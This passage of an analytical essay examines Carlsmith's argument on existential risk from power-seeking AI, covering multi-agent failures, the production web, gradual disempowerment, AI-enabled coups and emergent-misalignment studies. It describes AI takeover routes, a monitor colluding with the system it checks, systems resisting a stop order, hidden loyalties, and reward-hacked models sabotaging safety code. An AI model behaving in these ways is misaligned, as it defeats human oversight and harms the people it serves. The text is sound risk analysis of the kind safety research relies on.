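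The answer can change both of the first two premises. Imagine that by 2060 AI services do nearly all the world's work, including corporate and military strategy, although no single service is an APS system:

- If only individual systems can qualify, premise 1 may be false, despite the enormous power of AI in this world. A takeover by the combined services would then count towards the narrow remainder.
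- If a collection can qualify, premise 1 is true as long as people could feasibly assemble one that plans with an understanding of power. Premise 2 is also true if they have strong incentives to do so. The same takeover could then satisfy all six premises, and the product would include it.

Carlsmith's definition allows a collection of systems to qualify as an APS system, so his 80% for premise 2 already covers incentives to assemble such collections. His remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that many tasks don't need agentic planning combined with strategic awareness. People might then rely on specialized systems that don't together make up an APS system, or on neural networks that lack these properties. A reader who excludes all collections would need lower credences for premises 1 and 2 and a correspondingly larger remainder.

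If people choose the objectives and can reject a plan, the services may never form an autonomous agent. But as Carlsmith notes, a person whose work doesn't meaningfully constrain the system might as well be another module. He also expects pressure to remove people as they become the slowest part of the process.

### Can passive damage be existential?

An AI system could cause existential harm without being an agent, because a tool can be dangerous enough on its own. Nuclear weapons don't plan, but people have deployed them in ways that mean a mistake could kill hundreds of millions. People and institutions can supply the planning and strategic awareness that an AI system lacks. A government could decide what to do and when, while the system only carries out tasks at a superhuman level. If the government wants to seize power, this is misuse. But an institution with ordinary aims could also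 build the system into weapons or essential services and cause a catastrophe by accident.

People could lose control permanently even if no AI system tries to keep control. Another argument AI Impacts lists is that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions over to them and lose control of the future. A reasonable objection is that people already use software far superior to them at many tasks without seeming to lose control. They may also be able to make AI systems compete for their business, as companies do. Competition would protect people much less if all the systems had the same fault, or if nobody could still do the work without them.

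Carlsmith replies by drawing a contrast with nuclear contamination, arguing that ordinary malfunctions cause passive damage, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to stop it. People also learn from accidents. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to avoid a repeat. Nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in some countries, and AI accidents might make people similarly cautious.

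This reply is convincing for failures that develop slowly and stay in one place, but some failures spread. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy for power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, though they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. He also discusses an engineered virus with a significant chance of killing nearly everyone. If such a virus is possible, then something that doesn't plan could cause an existential catastrophe. Ofria's organisms also show that replicators can evolve to evade control. Still, Ofria could have switched off his computer at any time, and the organisms adapted only through mutation and selection, whereas a planning agent might foresee the next safety measure before anyone tried it.

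A failure can also disable the means of recovering from it. For example, the AI systems that run the power grid might fail at the same time as those that run communications and transport. Engineers need communications and transport to restart the grid, and both need electricity. If people have relied on the systems for decades, few may remember how to work without them. Even though the systems don't resist repair, people may be unable to repair them before most of the population dies.

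Even then, some people would probably survive, and they could try to repair a failed grid or build another without opposition from a power-seeking agent, which would have a reason to keep them weak. This is the strongest part of the passive-damage argument. An existential catastrophe without any agent therefore needs something else to make it permanent, such as damage that leaves too few survivors to recover. That makes it less likely than a temporary disaster of the same initial size, but still possible.

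### The shift to agents

If premise 2 is false in the way Carlsmith has in mind, non-APS systems are "basically the only game in town". Premise 2 looks less likely to be false in that way than it did in 2021. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith judges that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions he considers necessary for dangerous power-seeking, including choosing plans by certain criteria, carrying them out coherently and caring about their results. He adds that AI companies want systems that can finish a week-long coding project or run a business, so he expects agents to meet or nearly meet the conditions by default.

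This is a judgment about what agents can do and what companies want from them, not about how much of the world's AI work agents now do. He is also less sure about one of the conditions, that an agent cares about results far enough ahead to gain and use power, because many useful tasks are short. He still thinks people could get a lot of useful work from AI systems that aren't dangerous in this way.

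Suppose this evidence halves the 20% chance that premise 2 is false, given premise 1. The probability that premise 2 is the first to fail then drops by 6.5 percentage points, from 13% to 6.5%. If the other credences stay the same, 3.9 of the points removed go to cases where premise 3 is the first to fail. Only 0.6 points go to the probability that all six premises are true, which rises from 5.1% to about 5.8%.

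The shift to agents makes non-agentic systems less common, but it does much less to reduce the chance that one of them holds a critical role, and one may be enough to start a disaster. In the US military's strategy for linking its forces, AI organizes and analyzes incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the plan for carrying out this strategy includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications.

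## Harm from many AI systems that each do what they were built to do

Premise 5 counts power-seeking in aggregate, so the product of the six premises' probabilities already includes a catastrophe that hundreds of misaligned systems cause together, even if they also compete with each other. Carlsmith compares humans in such a world to chimpanzees today. No one person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees have no say in how humans run it.

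The systems don't have to coordinate either. Carlsmith points out that each decision to deploy a system may add very little risk, while many together add a lot. Suppose 1,000 deployments each have an independent 0.1% chance of ending in a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If failures like these involve misaligned power-seeking and add up to a permanent loss of human control, all six premises can be true, and the probability obtained by multiplying the premises' probabilities includes this catastrophe.

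The six-premise argument leaves out catastrophes caused by many AI systems whose objectives are each what their operators wanted. Each company's AI earns money for the company and each army's AI defends its country, but together they produce a result nobody wanted. Misaligned behavior is unintended by definition, so an AI system that wins contracts or lobbies legislators because its owner wants it to is not misaligned, however much power it gains.

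A catastrophe of this kind falls only in the broad remainder. Which premise fails first depends on the rest of the world. It could be premise 3, if practically PS-aligned systems turn out to be easy to build, or premise 4 or 5, if some other systems seek power in misaligned ways and people contain them.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

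Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but fail to work together. Two self-driving cars heading straight at each other will miss if both swerve to their own right. They will collide if one manufacturer's cars swerve right and the other's swerve left. Each manufacturer could test its own cars against each other for years without finding the problem. Hammond and colleagues include a case study of this kind of coordination failure in driving, where the agents have to cooperate without having practiced together.

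Nobody gains from miscoordination, so people have good reason to fix it once they find it. A common standard would solve the problem of the two cars. But making AI systems more alike also makes them more likely to share a weakness and fail together, as in the correlated failures discussed earlier.

In a conflict, agents with different goals do damage in pursuing them. Andrew Critch gives an example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. A system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, which starts a war that kills everyone. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and in another, people retaliate because the system has misinformed them.

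The malfunction resembles the nuclear false alarms described earlier. Critch argues that the policy of answering threats with threats turns a small error into a war. Better sensors would make the error rarer but wouldn't change the policy.

Such a war might happen without a malfunction. Each government's AI adviser could honestly recommend threatening instant retaliation, because such threats usually deter attacks. If both governments follow this advice, neither has time to back down in a crisis. An adviser good enough to trust with nuclear weapons should arguably foresee this danger and warn about it. So this version requires governments to overestimate their advisers, perhaps because the same systems have done well in other fields.

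Competition can also make agents seize things they have no direct use for. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders locked away ramps, which kept the seekers from climbing over their defenses. As Carlsmith notes, the researchers weren't trying to discourage this, so the players were not misaligned by the researchers' standard. Two armies or companies with loyal AI systems might compete for energy and computing power in the same way, each taking more than it needs so that the other can't have it.

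Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else. Suppose two companies let AI agents set their prices, and both agents learn that prices stay high if neither undercuts the other. The owners get what they wanted, and customers pay more. In a different kind of case, AI systems secretly cooperate against their own operators, as when an AI monitor covers up for the system it is supposed to check. Carlsmith lists illicit coordination with other AI systems among his examples of power-seeking, so the premises can cover cooperation against operators but not the pricing case.

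### A game that loyal agents lose

A small game shows how agents can serve their principals (the people or companies they act for) and still leave all of them worse off. Ten companies each have an AI agent that decides whether to keep human review of its company's decisions. Dropping the review saves a company $3 million a year, but it makes the market harder for people to understand and correct, which costs every company $0.5 million, including the one that dropped the review.

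The table gives the yearly result for one company in millions of dollars, depending on what the other nine do.

| Other companies that drop review | This company keeps review | This company drops review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 9 | −4.5 | −2 |

Whatever the others do, the company is $2.5 million better off if it drops the review. Each agent therefore recommends dropping it, and each company loses $2 million. If they had all kept the review, none would have lost anything. Making the agents more loyal or better at arithmetic wouldn't change their advice, as long as each takes the other companies' choices as given.

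An enforceable agreement would change this. A fine of more than $2.5 million for dropping the review would make keeping it the better choice for every company. The agreement would have to include at least seven of the ten companies. If seven keep the review and three don't, the seven lose $1.5 million each, which is less than the $2 million each would lose without an agreement. If only six keep it, they lose $2 million each, so the agreement leaves them no better off. The three companies outside a seven-member agreement gain $1.5 million each, so every member is tempted to leave.

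The game leaves out some things that help in practice. Companies that deal with each other year after year can punish one that breaks an agreement, and capable AI agents might be good at negotiating agreements and checking that others keep them. The game also assumes that a company can bring its human reviewers back at any time, and matters are worse if it can't. For a game like this to end in an existential catastrophe, the losses would have to keep growing until nobody could reverse the choice.

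### Failures among current agents

*More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* describes a study of how groups of language-model agents fail, by Mert Cemri and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They grouped the failures into problems with specifying the task, coordinating the agents and verifying the result. Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026) reports that the study drew on 1,600 annotated traces (records of what agents did) from seven software frameworks and distinguished 14 kinds of failure.

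This is good evidence that capable models don't automatically make a capable team, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Such frameworks generally assign several agents to one user's task, so most of the failures are closer to miscoordination than to conflict between rival principals. The usual result is a failed task, which the user can try again. Cemri and colleagues also tested fixes and built more robust systems, so at least some of the failures are repairable. The number of failure types doesn't measure how often each occurs or how much damage it does.

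Besides the driving study, Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes a case study on how networks of AI systems can spread falsehoods and bias as they pass information along. This could happen even if each system faithfully passes on what it received. In a third case study, agents attack the agents overseeing them without being prompted to. That is closer to misaligned behavior, so it bears more on Carlsmith's premises than on the route they omit.

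None of these studies tests the combination that matters most here, in which loyal agents act for competing principals, the stakes are high and nobody can undo the result. The case for expecting harm from this combination rests mainly on stories and arguments about incentives.

### The production web

Critch's best-known story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software turns out to be good enough to manage staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing start to trade mainly with each other, and eventually they can operate without any outside input. Critch calls this network the production web.

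The companies then replace nearly all their human workers, giving them generous retirement packages. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Since the web also supplies people with cheap goods, it is hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are endangering them, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing and use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

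Critch retells the story with the steps in a different order. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and stricter countries have to follow. Every version ends the same way because competition favors faster production, whoever provides it. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

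Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that the roles in a market predict the outcome better than the particular companies do. To understand the risk, one would ask whether the market has monopolies or unions and whether companies can capture their regulators. Critch advises against treating these processes as agents, because he thinks doing so would confuse people more than it would help.

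Like the similar story in the accountability tree, the production web may be a case of ordinary misalignment rather than of systems doing what their operators want. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which training shaped to produce good business results. An automated chief executive that served its shareholders would presumably warn them that their drinking water was running out and spend some of the company's wealth on more. If it predicts that they will die and carries on regardless, its objectives are faulty by almost any standard.

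In the fastest version of the story, automated organizations publish selected news to win public support, and armed drones pressure heads of state to give up nuclear weapons. If nobody intended this, it is misaligned power-seeking, and the probability calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the six premises should include the resulting catastrophe.

A version that clearly belongs in the remainder has to explain how people could lose control even if the systems are loyal. Suppose the automated chief executive meets the board every week to check that its decisions are what the board wants. Rival companies have stopped holding such meetings and are moving faster, so the board tells the system to act without weekly review. The system warns that it will make more decisions the board dislikes, and the board accepts this. If the board would have vetoed one decision in 10,000, a million unreviewed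 decisions include about 100 that it would have stopped. Every board might prefer that all companies slow down, but none wants to be the only one. This is the earlier game with ten companies, except that each round makes it harder to bring back human review.

### How people could lose influence gradually

The production web concentrates on companies, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. The paper argues that these institutions now serve human interests fairly well, partly because of deliberate choices people make, such as voting or boycotting a company. The more important reason it gives is that the institutions can't function without human labor and thought. If AI replaces both, the institutions will have much less reason to serve people, who will also be much less able to influence them.

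In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labor has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies have a reason to make those things. If AI does the work, most of the money will no longer go to workers. Unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, companies will have less reason to make what people need.

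Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push companies this way. AI systems are easy to copy and can work without rest, whereas human experts need years of training. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, but face few similar costs for AI. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, leaving employers more dependent on AI.

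Wages may not give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. People might therefore be benefiting from AI shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

Governments depend on people for taxes, administration and security. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less and can often ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have a similar effect. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and army, and those people can refuse orders or join a revolt. Automated security forces would remove that limit on what a government can do to its population.

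The argument about culture is that an idea can't spread for long if it destroys the people who hold it, but AI systems could pass ideas to one another without that constraint. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became part of later models' training data. Models from other companies can now fall into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, and developers now usually take steps to prevent the behavior, so the case shows only that AI can help spread a cultural pattern.

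One institution could be used to protect people from another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the government for their income just when it no longer depended on them for taxes. This is a weakness of the proposal, but it doesn't mean every government would abuse its position. Some oil-rich countries have treated their citizens much better than others.

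The severity of the harm would depend on how far the process goes. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little influence over the economy or government. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because automated companies outbid them for land and energy. The absolute version could easily be an existential catastrophe. The relative version is more debatable, since someone who cares mainly about how well people live might consider it a good future. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of potential because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

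Gradual disempowerment might also be harder to reverse than the accidents discussed earlier, because people trying to recover would face active opponents even if no AI system had aims of its own. Nobody opposes recovery from those accidents, but a government could order automated police to stop protests, and companies could use obedient AI lobbyists to block reforms.

### The words that exclude it

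Gradual disempowerment could have the same result as premise 5, the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, but the premises exclude its cause. Premise 4 requires AI systems to "seek power in unintended and high-impact ways", and to do so "because of problems with their objectives". Premise 5 says that "some of this power-seeking" leads to disempowerment, and the word "this" limits it to the kind of power-seeking in premise 4.

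An AI system might manage investments so well that its clients give it more money every year, until systems like it control most of the world's capital. If it never tries to gain or keep this control for itself, it isn't seeking power. If it does try, but only because its owners asked it to win more clients, its power-seeking is intended. In both cases, its objectives meet its owners' standard.

The boundary between this kind of harm and power-seeking is harder to find in practice. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include AI systems that increase human reliance on them or manipulate politics, and he says a misaligned system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. If AI came to run most companies and people depended on it, the systems might be encouraging this dependence because of faulty objectives, or people might keep choosing it. These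 two cases might look identical for decades. If the dependence becomes permanent and catastrophic, the six-premise argument covers the first case but not the second.

People could have good reasons to keep delegating decisions to AI. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) gives a version of the delegation argument in which AI eventually becomes so capable that people only get worse outcomes by deciding for themselves. Each person may be right to defer to AI and still be unable to take control back later.

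Carlsmith wants people to share power with AI agents only if they choose to do so "on purpose, with full knowledge." In gradual disempowerment, people choose many of the steps without choosing the outcome. Gradual disempowerment is therefore relevant to his concern in premise 6 about unintentional disempowerment, but it doesn't satisfy premise 5.

Research on how people use chatbots helps only a little in telling whether this process has begun, because a chat log can show that one person has stopped thinking independently but not that a government no longer needs its citizens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of everyday language model use, distinguishes disempowerment from deference. Following an AI system's advice need not be a problem, but it can become one if it distorts people's perceptions of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own. The paper describes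 the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the kind it studies.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, like a sudden AI takeover. In an accumulative one, many less severe harms wear down a society until it can't withstand a further shock. Her example combines manipulation, digital and biological security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, none of which has to threaten humanity on its own.

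Chin gives a similar definition of gradual loss of control and describes one pathway in more detail. In this pathway, AI becomes capable enough for widespread use and displaces people from their jobs, so they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Chin notes that much of the risk management would have to happen late in this sequence, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. We couldn't learn much about whether people will be able to buy food by testing one model before its release.

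Kasirzadeh's account also differs somewhat from *Gradual Disempowerment*. Hers ends with a collapse that a critical event sets off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without a collapse, while the economy continues to grow.

Whether Carlsmith's premises cover a risk doesn't depend on whether the risk is decisive or accumulative. He explicitly doesn't assume that AI capabilities will increase suddenly, and the premises can hold even if misaligned systems take several decades to gain power. They can also fail to hold in a fast catastrophe, such as a war that is over in an hour.

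| Speed | With misaligned power-seeking | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | One misaligned system seizes control | Loyal military systems start a war |
| Gradual | Many misaligned systems slowly gain control | People delegate until institutions no longer need them |

If each of these ends in an existential catastrophe by 2070, the product can include both cases in the middle column but neither in the last column. A reader who adds a separate estimate for all accumulative risks would therefore count some catastrophes twice.

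### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios are unlikely to happen as described because they reflect too little attention to how societies behave. In his view, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the problem worse and show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Real societies contain groups with conflicting interests, and people who stand to lose their jobs or political influence can organize.

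Jedlička also points out that people act on their expectations. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank may fail even if it was sound. Expectations about AI could have equally large effects long before the technology justifies them. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door. Somebody has to invent the technology, but people still decide whether to use it.

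This criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily", because companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But they provide no way to tell whether resistance would be stronger than the pressure to automate. In the game with ten companies, a fine of $2 million would change nothing and a fine of $3 million would solve the problem. We can't tell from the direction of the incentives which fine a real government would impose.

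Resistance wouldn't necessarily lead to a good outcome. Jedlička suggests that the most consequential disruptions may come from social conflicts provoked by people's expectations of advanced AI. Such a conflict might end in sensible limits on automation, but it might also lead a frightened government to automate its police sooner. His criticism is therefore a reason to think the particular path in *Gradual Disempowerment* is less likely, but it doesn't lower the total risk from routes outside the power-seeking argument by the same amount.

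Another difficulty is that gradual disempowerment is still vaguely defined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. Small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the proportion of popular content that people create. These measures would be useful, but nobody has established what level of any of them would be dangerous.

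This makes the hypothesis hard to test. A fall in labor's share of GDP from 60% to 50% would fit gradual disempowerment, but also an ordinary economic change from which people could recover. That share stayed stable through a century of automation, which is some evidence against the hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all kinds of mental work. The more kinds of work AI can do better and more cheaply than people, the weaker the historical evidence becomes.

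### Aligning one system or many

Critch and Carlsmith disagree about how much danger would remain if developers could reliably align each AI system. In a footnote, Carlsmith uses a framework by Critch and David Krueger that sorts problems by the number of people and AI systems involved. In the simplest case, one AI system has to do what one person or organization wants. In the most complex, many people with different interests rely on many AI systems. Critch thinks researchers should focus on the complex case. Carlsmith disagrees and writes that solving the simplest case would make him feel "substantially better about the situation", but he doesn't give an argument for this view.

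Critch argues that aligning or shutting down particular systems may not be enough to stop a process like the production web. Changing those systems might even be harder than changing the circumstances that produce the process, just as it can be easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member to stay behind. He recommends reducing competitive pressure and giving companies better ways to cooperate. But he considers work on particular systems and work on their circumstances both valuable and arguably necessary, so the dispute is mostly about which to prioritize.

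Carlsmith's side has a good argument. Aligned AI systems would warn their owners of a coming disaster, and almost no owner wants to die. A few large countries control most of the world's economy and could force companies to slow down. Their AI advisers could help them design an agreement and catch anyone who broke it. These warnings and this advice make many stories of catastrophe among loyal systems hard to believe.

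The weak point is that people often fail to act on good advice. Carlsmith gives climate change as an example when he discusses whether warnings about misaligned AI would be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the highest levels of government began paying attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. The comparison may fit gradual disempowerment even better, because each company would gain from automation immediately, while most of the harm would come later and fall on other people.

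Carlsmith's optimism is most convincing for sudden disasters that would kill the people making the decisions, and less convincing for a slow loss of influence during which most people become richer and no year seems like the right time to stop. Much also depends on what "aligned" means. A system that looks after its owner's long-term interests might refuse to help make the owner powerless, or at least object. But practical PS-alignment requires much less, and a system can have it while carrying out every shortsighted instruction it receives.

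This dispute matters most for worlds in which premise 3 is the first to fail, which have a probability of 31.2% on Carlsmith's 2021 credences. In some of these worlds, developers have largely solved the alignment problem that worried him. If he is right, those worlds are mostly safe from AI systems that compete on their owners' behalf, but they may still contain a good deal of the risk if Critch is right.

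## Misuse combined with misalignment

An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants will do so even if the owner wants to seize a country or kill many people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) describes this as a danger that would remain even if people solved alignment. Carlsmith deliberately leaves this danger out. But a catastrophe can involve both a malicious or reckless person and a system that nobody controls, and whether the six premises cover such a case depends on whose intentions count.

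### Systems that obey malicious people

Carlsmith's definition of alignment doesn't require the designers to be good people. He gives the example of Bob, who wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who has the same goal. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to make paperclips, even if doing so kills Bob. By the same standard, a system that a terrorist builds to kill everyone is fully aligned if it tries to kill everyone.

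Because the AI system is obeying its user, the damage it does doesn't count towards the trillion dollars in premise 4, which covers only unintended power-seeking. Premise 4 is false unless other AI systems do that much damage by seeking power in misaligned ways. If alignment is generally hard and this system happens to obey, premise 4 is the first to fail. If alignment is easy, premise 3 fails first. In both cases the catastrophe belongs only to the broad remainder.

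Misuse could lead to an existential catastrophe in several ways. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, considers war the greatest threat, because new technologies have often made wars more destructive and the path from war to mass death is clear. Martin rates a permanent worldwide totalitarian state as less plausible, since totalitarian states are rare. A slow decay of institutions seems more plausible but less likely to be existential. These ratings rest on "initial intuition and judgement", so they are more useful for deciding what to study than for estimating risk.

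*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* says that terrorism is an existential risk only if the scientific knowledge that AI spreads helps attackers more than defenders and if an attainable level of that knowledge is enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The post expresses a suspicion that both conditions hold but gives no details, to avoid helping an attacker. This is sensible, but it means readers can't check the claim.

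*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. It identifies three developments that would let the group do this without broad cooperation. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

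The result could closely resemble Carlsmith's scenario. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observed that ten of the eleven mechanisms he lists for an AI system to gain power would also work for a small group that controls advanced AI, and asked whether the report would read any differently with "power-hungry small group" in place of the misaligned system. Carlsmith replied that misuse definitely worries him too and that the two can be hard to distinguish. The main practical difference he mentioned was that misalignment makes certain kinds of technical work more relevant.

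The comparison overstates how close a coup would usually be to an existential catastrophe. A successful coup gives a group control of one country. To disempower nearly everyone permanently, the group would also have to control the rest of the world and make its rule outlast its founders. AI might help with both, but other governments would have AI too.

### Whose intentions count

Carlsmith generally asks what a system's designers intend. This works well if the designers are also the users, or want the same things as the users. Suppose a company trains a system to refuse to help with coups, and a general gets around the safeguards and uses it to take power. The company didn't intend this, so the power-seeking is unintended on a literal reading. If the system understood what the general was doing and helped anyway, its objectives are arguably at fault, because it put obeying him above the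 company's limits. All six premises could then be true of a coup that most people would call misuse. If the general tricked the system into believing it was preventing a coup, the fault is in its beliefs, and its behavior isn't misaligned.

Carlsmith says in a footnote that "intended" is ambiguous. Behavior can be intended without being foreseen, as when AlphaGo's designers intended it to play well but didn't foresee each of its moves. Designers may also have no intentions about some situations, such as a robot facing an asteroid impact. In those cases, he suggests asking whether the behavior would be unwanted. He doesn't use "unwanted" everywhere because designers might also want a game-playing program to play better or make them money, and its failure to do so isn't misalignment.

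The footnote doesn't cover cases where two people with influence over a system want different things. The word "unwanted" wouldn't help, since nearly everyone except the plotters would want to prevent a coup. Counting power-seeking as unintended only if nobody who directs the system intends it best fits Carlsmith's exclusion of misuse. This reading also fits his stated concern, disempowerment by systems that "we've lost control over", because someone still has control after a successful coup.

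One way to apply this reading is to ask whether the system would stop if the person directing it sincerely told it to. The case is misuse if the system would stop, and probably misaligned power-seeking if it would resist. The exception is a weapon that someone built so that nobody could recall it, because its resistance is intended.

The table shows whether the power-seeking is misaligned on each reading. "Yes" means all six premises can be true, so the product can include the catastrophe. "No" means the catastrophe belongs only to the broad remainder.

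| Case | The developer's intentions count | The intentions of whoever directs the system count |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds a system to seize power, and it obeys | No | No |
| An outsider uses a law-abiding developer's system to seize power | Yes, if its objectives are at fault | No |
| An operator orders an attack and loses control of the system | Yes | Yes, once control is lost |
| An insider gives a system a hidden loyalty | Yes | No |
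| A misaligned system recruits willing people | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse weakens institutions, and a misaligned system then takes over | Yes | Yes |

### An operator who loses control

Suppose a criminal group builds a system to disrupt another country's banks and tells it to spread to other computers and avoid removal. A week later the group has what it wanted and orders the system to stop, but the system keeps spreading. The group intended the power-seeking during the first week but not after it. If the system goes on to disempower humanity, the later damage alone will exceed a trillion dollars, so premises 4 and 5 can be true even though the disaster began as a crime.

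The takeover may not count as misalignment if the group had told the system to gain as much control as possible by any means. It would then resemble AlphaGo's moves, which nobody foresaw in detail but which served the goal its designers had given it. But if the group didn't want everything its instruction allowed, a system that understood this and took over anyway would still be misaligned.

A comment on *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* describes a stranger case. People have jokingly given open-source AI agents the explicit task of destroying the world. In the comment's scenario, an employee at a leading AI company plugs the newest model into one of these agents to show on Twitter that people exaggerate the risks of AI, and everyone dies. Nobody meant the instruction, so the destruction was unintended. The system is misaligned if it understood that the instruction was a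 joke and carried it out anyway.

These people don't need to be malicious. Another commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* asked about a "crazy teenager" who builds a misaligned APS system in a basement, in a world where alignment is easy for society at large. The teenager takes none of the precautions that even an ordinarily self-interested person would take. Premise 3 is false here, but the catastrophe still comes from misaligned power-seeking, so it belongs to the narrow remainder. The commenter would call it misuse if the builder wanted to cause enormous damage, but was unsure what to call it if the builder was merely reckless.

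How likely this is depends more on the least careful person with access than on how careful people are on average. Carlsmith notes that once anyone can build APS systems, more and more people will become able to unless there are active efforts to prevent it, and that they will differ in how much risk they accept. An easy alignment method protects everyone only if all the people building these systems use it.

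### Harmful training that spreads

A malicious operator may also lose control because training a system to harm other people changes its behavior in other ways too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) found an effect of this kind after further training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

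Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a good reason, such as a class on computer security, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant harms an unsuspecting user.

Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused these requests much more often but gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Obeying malicious users and being misaligned are therefore different failures, and a model can have one with little of the other.

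Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo, Taylor et al., 2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins et al., 2025) found the effect in reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers, and also found that a few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to largely reverse it.

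These rates don't measure the probability of a takeover, because a model that says it would enslave humanity hasn't made a plan to do so. Betley and colleagues also chose their eight questions partly because those questions drew interesting answers, and an open model from Alibaba gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues tested behavior closer to power-seeking. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious actors in test scenarios. When they asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still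 cheated but mostly didn't become misaligned in these other ways.

These experiments are good evidence that harmful training can have wider effects than the trainer wants. They make it more plausible that a group that trains a system to deceive its victims will get a system that also deceives the group. The group could try to avoid this, perhaps by presenting the harm as justified or adding examples of honest behavior towards its own members. But it would need to notice the problem first, and a small criminal group may test its systems less than an AI company does. None of the experiments shows a model pursuing power over a long period against the people who trained it.

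### A loyalty the developer doesn't know about

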